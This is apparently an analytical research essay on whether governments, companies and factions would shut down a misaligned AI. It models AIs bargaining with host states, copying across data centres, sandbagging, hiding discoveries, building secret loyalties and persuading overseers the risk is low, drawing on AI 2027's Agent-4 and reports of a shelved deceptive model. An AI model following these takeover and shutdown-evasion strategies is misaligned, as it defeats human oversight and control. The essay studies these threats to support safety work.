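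Cold War history gives some reason to doubt that an AI could buy allies with gifts. Stephen Walt examined whether states in the Middle East chose their allies to get American or Soviet aid, and Schweller reports that Walt found little evidence that they did. An AI might do better, because it could offer technology that nobody else would sell. But a government on good terms with its neighbours and the United States would probably want another reason to ally with it.

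### Which governments would be likeliest to accept

Schweller's work on bandwagoning helps to explain why a state might side with an AI. In his account, states balance to protect what they have, and they usually bandwagon to get something they want. A state needs a serious threat before it will balance effectively, but it can bandwagon without feeling threatened. Theories based only on responses to threats therefore don't explain the behaviour of revisionist states, which want to change the existing order. Schweller calls some of their bandwagoning "predatory buck-passing", because they let another power fight and then collect part of the gains. A revisionist government might hope to let an AI break American dominance, and to take a disputed province or a larger regional role while the Americans were busy.

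States that are content with the existing order would be much harder to recruit. Japan and Germany already have wealth, security and powerful allies, and they would risk all of these by hosting a misaligned AI. The scenario's list of loyal allies fits this prediction well, but its list of hosts is harder to explain. Although Iran and Russia openly oppose the American-led order, it is not obvious why a share of the spoils would tempt Brazil.

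Fear of the United States may explain Brazil better than greed does. If a government sees the United States as its greatest threat, Walt's theory would predict that it allies with the AI to balance against the United States. The political scientist Steven David made a related argument, which he called omnibalancing, that leaders in poorer countries sometimes appease a less dangerous enemy so they can deal with a more dangerous one at home or abroad. Balancing theory therefore predicts a united front against an AI only if most governments see the AI as their greatest threat.

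The measures that would win a host state back depend on its motive. A government that was balancing against the United States might leave the AI if it received a real say in how the Americans used their own systems. The same offer might do little for a government that wanted its neighbour's territory. Threats could work better against a government seeking territory, but they could easily confirm the fears of one that was worried about American power.

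A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. The political scientist Deborah Larson argued that siding with a powerful state can help a weak government survive by ending foreign subversion, undermining its domestic rivals and bringing in economic aid. An AI could offer similar help to a ruler who expected to lose power or go to prison, and that ruler might accept even if the deal was terrible for the country. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might also be more willing to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, accepting greater risk to avoid falling behind.

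Existing sanctions would also make refusal less attractive. North Korea trades little with the West, so the threat of a trade embargo would hardly worry it, but it also has few advanced chips to offer. The governments with the strongest motive to accept the AI's offer tend to have the least to contribute. China has large industries, nuclear weapons and a rivalry with the United States, but it also has capable AI systems of its own, so it has less need of a foreign one.

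States could move between these categories quickly. Rynning and Ringsmose, in *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?*, complain that modern realists tend to treat states as either all satisfied or all revisionist, and so have a poor grasp of how international change happens. A country could be satisfied with today's order and still object strongly to one in which a single rival controlled superintelligence. As that prospect came closer, some governments that now have no reason to shelter an AI might find a reason to do so.

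### Whether the AI and its host could trust each other

A host state would be helping the AI become stronger than the state itself, which creates a commitment problem. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identified such problems as one of two main causes of war between rational states, along with private information that states have reason to misrepresent. Goldstein applied this reasoning to relations between AIs and humanity in general, but a commitment problem could just as easily divide an AI from its human allies.

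Suppose an AI and its host share output worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, they destroy a fifth of the output from then on, and the winner keeps the rest. In the first period the host would win 90% of the time, because it can still cut off the power. By the second period the AI is strong enough to win 90% of the time.

If the host turns against the AI at once, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each period, or 1.44 over both. If it waits, the AI will be able to get 0.72 by fighting in the second period and will not accept less, which leaves the host at most 0.28. Even if the AI gives the host everything in the first period, the host gets at most 1.28 in total. The host therefore does better to shut the AI down immediately, whatever the AI promises.

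The result depends on how much the balance of power changes between the two periods. If the AI had only an even chance of winning in the second period, it could get just 0.4 by fighting. The host could then keep up to 0.6, for a total of up to 1.6, and the partnership would be worth continuing. Powell (2006) showed that the kinds of commitment problem Fearon had described are closely related, and that the same basic mechanism appears in preventive war and pre-emptive attacks. In this example, the problem comes from a large, rapid shift in power. An AI improving slowly would therefore be a more acceptable partner than one improving fast, though it would also have less to offer.

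The simplest answer to the problem is for the AI to hand over a working technology before it asks for more computing power. The host could keep the technology if the partnership ended. But the example shows that if power shifts fast enough, even handing over all of the first period's output is not enough. A host that cannot fully understand the technology also cannot be sure that it will keep working without the AI or that the AI has not built in a hidden weakness.

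The two sides might also come to depend on each other. If a fight would destroy two fifths of the output instead of one fifth, the host in the first example could expect only 1.08 from turning on the AI at once, but could get up to 1.46 by waiting. In the scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner rely on this kind of dependence for a time because neither can seize power alone. But a human host could not count on the dependence to last, because an AI may need people to run power stations and build factories at first, and then replace them with robots.

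Rulers once addressed this problem by exchanging relatives as hostages, so that each side would lose someone precious if it broke its word. A state hosting an AI would similarly control the AI's data centre, and Agent-4 stresses that its hosts can switch it off. But this threatens the AI only if the copy in that data centre matters to it. An AI with copies in a dozen other countries could lose one without much harm, so each additional host would reduce the others' leverage.

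A common enemy can keep allies together as long as it remains dangerous. The AI would have good reason to treat its hosts well if it needed their help against the United States, and the hosts would have reason to overlook its faults. The arrangement would be least reliable after a victory, when the AI no longer needed its hosts. It could also break down earlier if the enemy offered one partner a better deal, as happens to Agent-4's hosts.

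Shulman suggested another reason an AI might keep its promises. If it gained control of vast resources, it could reward its allies generously with a tiny fraction of them. This makes the promise somewhat more believable, but only for an AI that sees some value in keeping its word. Once it no longer needed human help, an AI that cared only about its own goals might withhold even that fraction, and the host would have no way to enforce the promise.

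A government might still accept without trusting the AI. Let *q* be the chance that the AI keeps its word or that the host manages to keep control of it, and *G* the value of the partnership if so. Let *b* be the benefits that the host enjoys before any betrayal, *s* the cost of sanctions, and *U* the value of refusing. If betrayal would leave the host with nothing further, it gains by accepting when

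*b* − *s* + *q* × *G* > *U*

With invented values of 5 for *b*, 10 for *s*, 90 for *G* and 40 for *U*, the government should accept only if it thinks *q* is above one half, which would be a very optimistic view of a misaligned AI. If the AI raises its advance payment from 5 to 20, the threshold falls to one third. If the government instead expects that refusing would leave it a powerless American client, so that refusing is worth only 10, the threshold for the original offer is one sixth.

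The value of refusing also depends on what other governments do. A country that turns the AI away may be safe if everyone else does the same. But if it expects a neighbour to accept, refusing will no longer keep the AI from gaining power, and may leave the country facing a much stronger neighbour. This is why Shulman's point that others may take the deal matters. It also gives the AI a reason to exaggerate how many governments have already accepted. Governments that accept later should expect worse terms, however, because an AI with several hosts needs each new one less.

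The AI also has reasons to be wary of a host, which could take its technology, study the AI to learn how to defeat it, and then hand it over to the United States in exchange for an end to sanctions. The AI could protect itself by finding several hosts, withholding essential knowledge or making the host's army depend on it. Each of these precautions would reduce the host's control, and a cautious government would notice this and resist. The early partnership might therefore be much more limited than the AI wanted, perhaps a few isolated data centres doing civilian work.

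Better technology for making commitments could help. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might let countries bind themselves to agreements in ways they cannot now. In the scenario, the three AIs design a fourth to enforce their deal, and they can trust it because they built it. Human leaders also agree to be governed by it, but they cannot tell what it is really designed to do. A host state would have the same problem with any guarantee it needed the AI's help to understand.

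The United States also has a commitment problem. It may sincerely offer to share its AI systems today, but once it has superintelligence, nobody else will be able to make it keep sharing. Potential hosts in the scenario therefore have to choose between two partners that both expect to outgrow them. The American offer would be more convincing if it gave other countries things that were hard to take back, such as chips on their own soil instead of access to US data centres. Those chips would make inspections more important, since they could also run the AI that the offer was meant to keep out.

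Even a host that trusted its AI would have to worry about its neighbours, because it could not convincingly promise never to use its new power against them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two causes of war to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that both, but especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state rising quickly with the help of a misaligned AI would give its rivals an additional reason to attack early. They would be most tempted while the host was still weak, before the AI had delivered most of what it had promised.

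## The view that rivalry would lead each side to protect its own AI

The deterrent could also fail without any government choosing to side with an AI. A government or company might suspect that its own AI is misaligned and want to shut it down, but keep it running because a shutdown would give a rival the lead. The rival might be keeping a suspect AI running for the same reason, so both would be protecting an AI even though neither wants one to gain power.

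The people deciding would probably see the danger from a rival more clearly than the danger from their own AI. Early evidence of misalignment might be a few odd test results that experts interpret differently, whereas everyone could see that a competitor was two months behind. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the attitude they fear from officials to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the communists would be worse than risking nuclear war.

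### The race as a game

Suppose two rival governments each suspect their own leading AI. Each must either stop its AI or keep running it, without knowing what the other has chosen. Let *c* be the chance that an AI left running escapes human control. An escape would ruin both countries, so each government values it at 0.

The other values are invented. If both governments stop, each gets 60. If only one continues and its AI stays under control, that government gains a lasting lead worth 100 and the other gets 20. If both continue and both AIs stay under control, neither gains a lead, and each gets 50 because the race has been expensive and has damaged trust. Whether one AI escapes doesn't affect whether the other does, so the chance that both stay under control is (1 − *c*)².

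The table gives the average payoff to one government. The game looks the same to its rival.

| | *c* = 10%, rival stops | *c* = 10%, rival continues | *c* = 50%, rival stops | *c* = 50%, rival continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government stops | 60 | 18 | 60 | 10 |
| Government continues | 90 | 40.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

When the chance of escape is 10%, the government does better by continuing, whether or not its rival stops. The same is true for the rival, so both continue and each gets 40.5, although each would have got 60 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help much, because each government would want to continue even if it were certain that the other would stop. Getting both to stop requires changing the payoffs, for example by adding a penalty for continuing.

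At 50%, the government prefers to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, because if both governments stop or both continue, neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Both prefer stopping together, so they need confidence in each other more than they need penalties.

With these values, if the rival stops, continuing is better when 100(1 − *c*) is more than 60, which means *c* is below 40%. If the rival continues, continuing is better when 50(1 − *c*)² is more than 20(1 − *c*), which means *c* is below 60%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 40% and an assurance game when it is between 40% and 60%. Above 60%, a government should stop even if its rival doesn't, because a second dangerous AI would make things worse.

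Within the assurance game, the higher the risk, the less sure a government needs to be that its rival will stop. A government that puts *c* at 41% should stop only if it is about 85% sure that its rival will. That threshold falls to about 45% if it puts *c* at 45%, and to 20% if it puts *c* at 50%.

The value of the lead also matters. If leading were worth only 70 and falling behind left a country with 40, the prisoner's dilemma would end once the risk reached about 14%, and above 20% a government should stop whatever its rival does. Governments that expect AI to change the balance of power only modestly should therefore find it easier to give up a suspect system.

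*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, which helps explain why officials might disagree about which game they are in. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower all the others and keep control of its AI. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how fast and how powerful AI will become, but expect humans to lose control of it. The third group expects AI to replace much human work without letting one country defeat the rest. Two ministers could therefore share a forecast of an AI's abilities and still disagree about whether to switch it off, because one puts *c* at 10% and the other at 50%.

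Such a disagreement between governments would be worse. A government that puts the risk at 10% will continue whatever its rival does. The rival may put the risk at 50% and badly want a joint halt, but if it expects the first government to continue, it will too, since continuing is then worth 12.5 and halting only 10. Both suspect AIs therefore keep running because one government is optimistic. Rendall and colleagues mention a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for everyone. A misaligned AI could exploit this without making any deal abroad, just by convincing its own overseers that the risk was low.

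### Whether racing defeats itself

The argument for racing to build superintelligence may undermine itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and argues that these assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

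War is one danger, because a rival would have the same motive to attack the project as in MAIM. Tight security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could not keep pace by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

Another danger is losing control of the AI, which would be especially dangerous if the system could defeat every army. Katzke and Futerman also think that an AI would provide a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But sudden improvement leaves researchers little time to learn how to control the AI. So in the game above, whatever makes the lead worth 100 instead of 70 probably also raises *c*.

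Even a controlled superintelligence could harm the country that built it. The few people in charge of it would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. The American government might therefore destroy democracy at home by racing to build superintelligence, even if its aim was to protect democracy from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence, and satellites can already detect the construction of very large data centres.

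This is a strong reply to people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. But it depends heavily on the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2. Leaders who were confident of controlling their AI would value victory far more, and the argument that a rational government would see the danger might not persuade them.

Distrust can also lead countries that understand the risk to build superintelligence anyway. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which would lead either to the same disaster or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build the AI, even though it knows it is risking human extinction. A treaty that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse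 the decision.

Such a treaty would be easier to check before anyone had built the AI than afterwards. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence because a project to build it would look different from civilian AI work and would not yet be part of the economy. A suspect AI that already managed power grids or army supplies would be much harder to inspect, because a foreign inspector might have to see what the chips in those systems were doing to confirm that the AI had stopped.

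Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety if necessary. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes an American government that cares about alignment and a Chinese government that does not attack first. The leading country would also have to be willing to give up some of its lead when the time came.

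### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which American officials face that decision over Agent-4, OpenBrain's most capable system. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests it has been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Measurements of its internal activity also show signs of reasoning about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. Each result could be a fluke, but together they worry the safety team. The team wants to freeze Agent-4 and return to an older, weaker model, but DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is two months behind.

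After a whistleblower leaks the team's warning, the government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain jointly with the company's leaders. The worried researchers tell the committee that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice the American lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

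In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The extra training removes the warning signs but leaves Agent-4 misaligned, and Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. By then DeepCent is three months behind. After hearing Chinese experts' frightening arguments about misalignment, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the United States should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

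This refusal shows that the Americans in the story are in a prisoner's dilemma. They prefer to continue even though China has offered to stop, so more reassurance from China would probably not have changed their minds, though stronger evidence against Agent-4 might have.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 on the same evidence to slow down, because of public pressure and its own fears. It cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work. The copies contradict one another, and the researchers learn that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it planned to use to control its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

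Agent-4 made AI research 70 times faster, but its safer replacement makes it only 20 times faster, so OpenBrain loses its lead. To make up for this, the president has OpenBrain's five main American competitors sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. DeepCent now suspects that its own AI is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. China therefore has more reason than before to keep shielding its AI, even though OpenBrain has stopped shielding Agent-4. The Chinese government gives in to wishful thinking and chooses a quick safety method that seems likely to work.

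The two endings diverge on a committee decision that would change if two members switched their votes. The writers finished the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome. This suggests they found the decision to continue more natural, but it is not evidence of how a real committee would vote. The story is more useful for showing how hard it may be to get conclusive evidence while an AI is running at full speed. The proof against Agent-4 appears only after the committee has slowed it down, so officials who insisted on proof before slowing it down would not have found it.

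Shielding could also encourage an AI to take risks. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that an AI caught trying to escape during a race might not suffer much, because its developers might retrain it hastily and ineffectively. This raises *F*, the value of failure in the earlier inequality. If success is worth 100 and restraint 60, raising *F* from 0 to 30 means an attempt becomes worthwhile at about a 43% chance of success instead of 60%.

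### What AI companies did in 2026

Companies compete similarly for customers and investors, but they are subject to a government that could make them all stop at once. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes the signatories' view that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone.

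Despite that headline, the petition fits an assurance game just as well. In both games, slowing down alone leaves a company worse off. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it were sure that the others had slowed, and a petition can't show that. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories want a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Verification might be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require enforcement. The companies also looked to joint action. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, and that OpenAI thought democratic governments should set the rules.

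Later in the year both companies accepted some delay on their own. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), it did worse than the previous model on tests of staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

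OpenAI publicly gave up a planned product because of the kind of behaviour that worries alignment researchers, which is evidence against the idea that competition always wins. But a company can withhold a model from customers while its own staff keep using it, and in *AI 2027* Agent-4 does its damage entirely inside OpenBrain. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. Shelving a product does not test that promise, because it would be harder to give up a model that is speeding up the company's own research.

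Anthropic's delay came earlier in the process, before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

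The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though its forecasters suspect that this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, including much of the work that leads to better models.

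The delay shows that a leading company will accept some commercial risk for safety before anything has gone wrong. It is weak evidence of whether a company would shield its own AI, because Anthropic postponed a model that did not yet exist and kept its current ones running. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But a company could believe that safe AI is possible in general while seriously doubting the model it is currently using.

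Anthropic's experiment with a waiting period addresses the problem more directly. The company plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Agent-4 gains its power by designing its successor, and a waiting period would give people time to test a model before it could do this. If Anthropic kept the rule through a period of very rapid progress, the forecasters think it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. They estimate that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. Either waiting period would help only if testers found the problem in time and managers acted on it.

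Anthropic had also made stopping less automatic by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. There is a reasonable case for making such commitments conditional on what competitors do, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company that promises to stop regardless gives them the lead. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a credible conditional promise could persuade a rival to stop too. But a firm commitment is most useful when competition makes it painful to keep. Without one, executives have to decide whether to stop when they have the strongest commercial reasons to continue. The change removed one safeguard against protecting a dangerous model, though it does not show that Anthropic was protecting one.

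Amodei thinks that competition can make companies more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks researchers who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could well spread better testing or outside audits, which help a company recruit and cost relatively little. It seems less likely to persuade a company to switch off its best model, since even a competitor that admired the decision could take its customers.

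Lifland doubts that companies or even one country could slow down for long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. This strategy makes sense in an assurance game, because a visible pause could convince China that a joint halt is possible, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would do better to use the pause to catch up.

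### Gaining influence by being useful

An AI that gained influence by being useful might never give people an occasion to stop, such as a vote on Agent-4 or a bad set of test results. People could hand over more and more work and decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's labour and support. If AIs supplied the labour, institutions would have less reason to serve people.

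The race ending of *AI 2027* shows how rivalry could speed this up. At the end of 2027, Agent-5 could attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works within the political system. It gives excellent advice, designs profitable products and trades favours between officials. Politicians and managers who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. It then warns the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs give Beijing the same warning about the United States. Both governments put AI in charge of more of their armed forces because they fear falling behind.

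In this story, the threat of shutdown deters Agent-5 only from a sudden coup. It chooses a slower route to power instead and meets little resistance. Each side sees its own AI as a defence against the other, so neither wants to restrict its own, and outsiders who call for restrictions have only circumstantial evidence.

Suppose a government gives an AI ten new responsibilities, one at a time, and each cuts the government's chance of being able to remove the AI by a tenth. After all ten, that chance is about 35% of what it was at the start, although no single step looked decisive. The government would also lose more by removing the AI, because it would give up all ten benefits at once while its rivals kept theirs. If it waits for clearer evidence, it could therefore be less able to act by the time it has better reasons to.

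A slow process also helps humans, because it gives researchers years to study the AI and lets a government withdraw some of the AI's responsibilities without shutting everything down. The AI has to behave well for most of that time, so people would at least enjoy the benefits. But good behaviour makes warnings less believable. In *AI 2027*, people come to mock safety researchers because the disasters they predicted have not happened, and some of the researchers decide they were wrong.

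Rivals could try to agree on limits before any AI reached them, so that crossing one would be a clear reason to respond. Several countries have already given assurances that humans will stay in charge of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision. Limits on civilian uses would be harder to define, because it is difficult to say when an AI has moved from advising on taxes or hospital budgets to setting them.

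## The view that factions within societies would back an AI

Some citizens might obstruct their government's attempt to shut down a misaligned AI. Some might want the AI's help in taking power. Others might see it as a worthy successor to humanity, be fond of it, or believe that fighting it was more dangerous than making deals with it. These people need not agree with one another, and many would not think of themselves as being on the AI's side.

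### People who want power

Coups are difficult partly because they need many people to cooperate. A general who wants to seize the capital needs soldiers who will obey, and a president who wants to ignore an election needs officials who will go along with it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle for someone who already leads an AI company, a government or an army, even in an established democracy.

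One route is to replace people with AIs that obey a single leader. In one of the report's examples, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival is rising. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders, including ones that could help the head of state stage a coup.

Another route is secret loyalty. A chief executive could tell the company's AIs to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. An army might eventually test its new robots, find nothing wrong, and deploy them even though they answered to the chief executive.

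A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself. The group might use it to design weapons without involving employees who could raise the alarm, or to hack into the army's existing robots. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the others from intervening.

If the AIs obey the plotters, the coup is not an AI takeover, because a few humans still rule. But the plotters could be wrong that their AI will obey them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup using a deceptively misaligned AI might well succeed until the AI seized power for itself. They think people would be less likely to use an AI that was obviously misaligned.

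An AI used in a coup could gain power over the plotters before they noticed. A leader controls an AI only while someone is able and willing to carry out an order to switch it off. At first the leader has human engineers and guards to do this, but the plot works by replacing them. Rehiring people later would be risky, since most would probably oppose the coup. The plotters also could not easily ask the rest of the government for help, because the AI would know enough to send them to prison. If the leader would lose power within a week of dismissing the AI, the AI would have the stronger position whatever its official role.

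Plotters could weaken the deterrent long before any coup. To hide an AI's secret loyalty, they would have to keep auditors away from training data and test results that might also show that the AI had aims of its own. Some defences in Forethought's report, such as independent audits and a rule that armies buy AI from several suppliers, would therefore help against both coups and AIs with their own aims. But fear of a coup could make matters worse, because a party that expected its opponents to build a loyal AI would have a reason to build one first.

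### People who want AI to inherit the future

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis forecast in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines ("artilects"). "Cosmists" would want to build them even if they might destroy humanity. "Terrans" would want to prevent this, and might strike first as the machines came closer to being built. De Garis expected the war between them to kill billions of people, because both sides would have late-21st-century weapons.

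Some people do hold views like the Cosmists'. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "humans exist as an intermediary step. A bootloader, if you will." (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.) Elon Musk has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Teslo, Musk first became interested in AI to fight this kind of thinking in Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Teslo does not think many people welcome human extinction.

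Teslo reports that a more common view in San Francisco is that humans should survive but let an AI direct their future. Critics call this view "handoverism". Teslo cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes of a godlike AI, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", but only after people are satisfied that it is fully aligned.

The two views differ on whether the AI must be benevolent. People who want to hand over power to a benevolent AI should oppose a misaligned one as strongly as anyone else does, and would side with it only if they mistook it for benevolent. Those who do not mind whether humans survive might back it without checking.

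A public dispute over handing authority to AI broke out in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote for Axios, citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control and that Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also defended human agency.

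Amodei answered the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". A follow-up article by Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting.

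Outside observers disagree about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The denial and the original report could both be accurate, since Amodei and some of Anthropic's staff may disagree. The staff's views matter whatever Amodei's are, because a developer's employees may have to carry out a shutdown.

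It is hard to say how many people hold these views. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Support for handover may also matter less than the belief that it is inevitable. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that many people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of governments and companies. Ball called this a "silent consensus" that exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). An engineer who thinks AI will end up in charge anyway has little reason to risk a career trying to prevent it.

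Mowshowitz argues that the leading companies disavow handover but have no better plan, and that the only stable alternative is not to build superintelligence. If that is right, many people who oppose handover could still be unprepared to resist one.

The general public is much less divided. In a survey of slightly more than 2,000 American adults by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI (Teslo, *Building an unpopular world*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten American adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). De Garis's Terrans would therefore greatly outnumber the Cosmists in the United States today, which makes a war between two mass movements look unlikely.

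Most Republicans and most Democrats share this concern, so neither party has an obvious reason to defend a misaligned AI. They differ more about the pace of AI development and foreign rivals. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and Republicans are more likely to call competition with countries such as China highly important. An AI suspected of misalignment might therefore divide the parties if its defenders could present it as a weapon against China.

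### People attached to a particular AI

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was an older model with a warm and often flattering manner. Many users protested, and some compared the change to losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Many of those users protested again.

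GPT-4o's fans delayed its retirement by about six months, though no one suggested that the model had organised them. OpenAI could easily give way because it was making a product decision, not responding to an emergency. A company with strong evidence that a model was dangerous would probably resist such pressure for longer. But early evidence is often weak, and a few days of hesitation might be enough for an AI to copy itself elsewhere.

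Such attachments may become more common if more people turn to AI for company. But people who are fond of an AI would not necessarily be willing to defend it against a government.

This faction might be the easiest to win back, because many of its members want a familiar personality and may not care which model produces it. A developer that had to withdraw a misaligned model could offer a safer one that talked the same way. Some users would reject the replacement as an impostor, but fewer users overall would have a reason to fight the shutdown.

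### People who think rights are safer than confrontation

Some people would oppose a shutdown because they think threatening AIs makes them more dangerous. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein make the best-known argument for this view in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). In their model, humanity and one misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by switching the AI off or retraining it, and the AI attacks by making humans permanently unable to interfere. The first number in each cell of the table is humanity's payoff and the second is the AI's.

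| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

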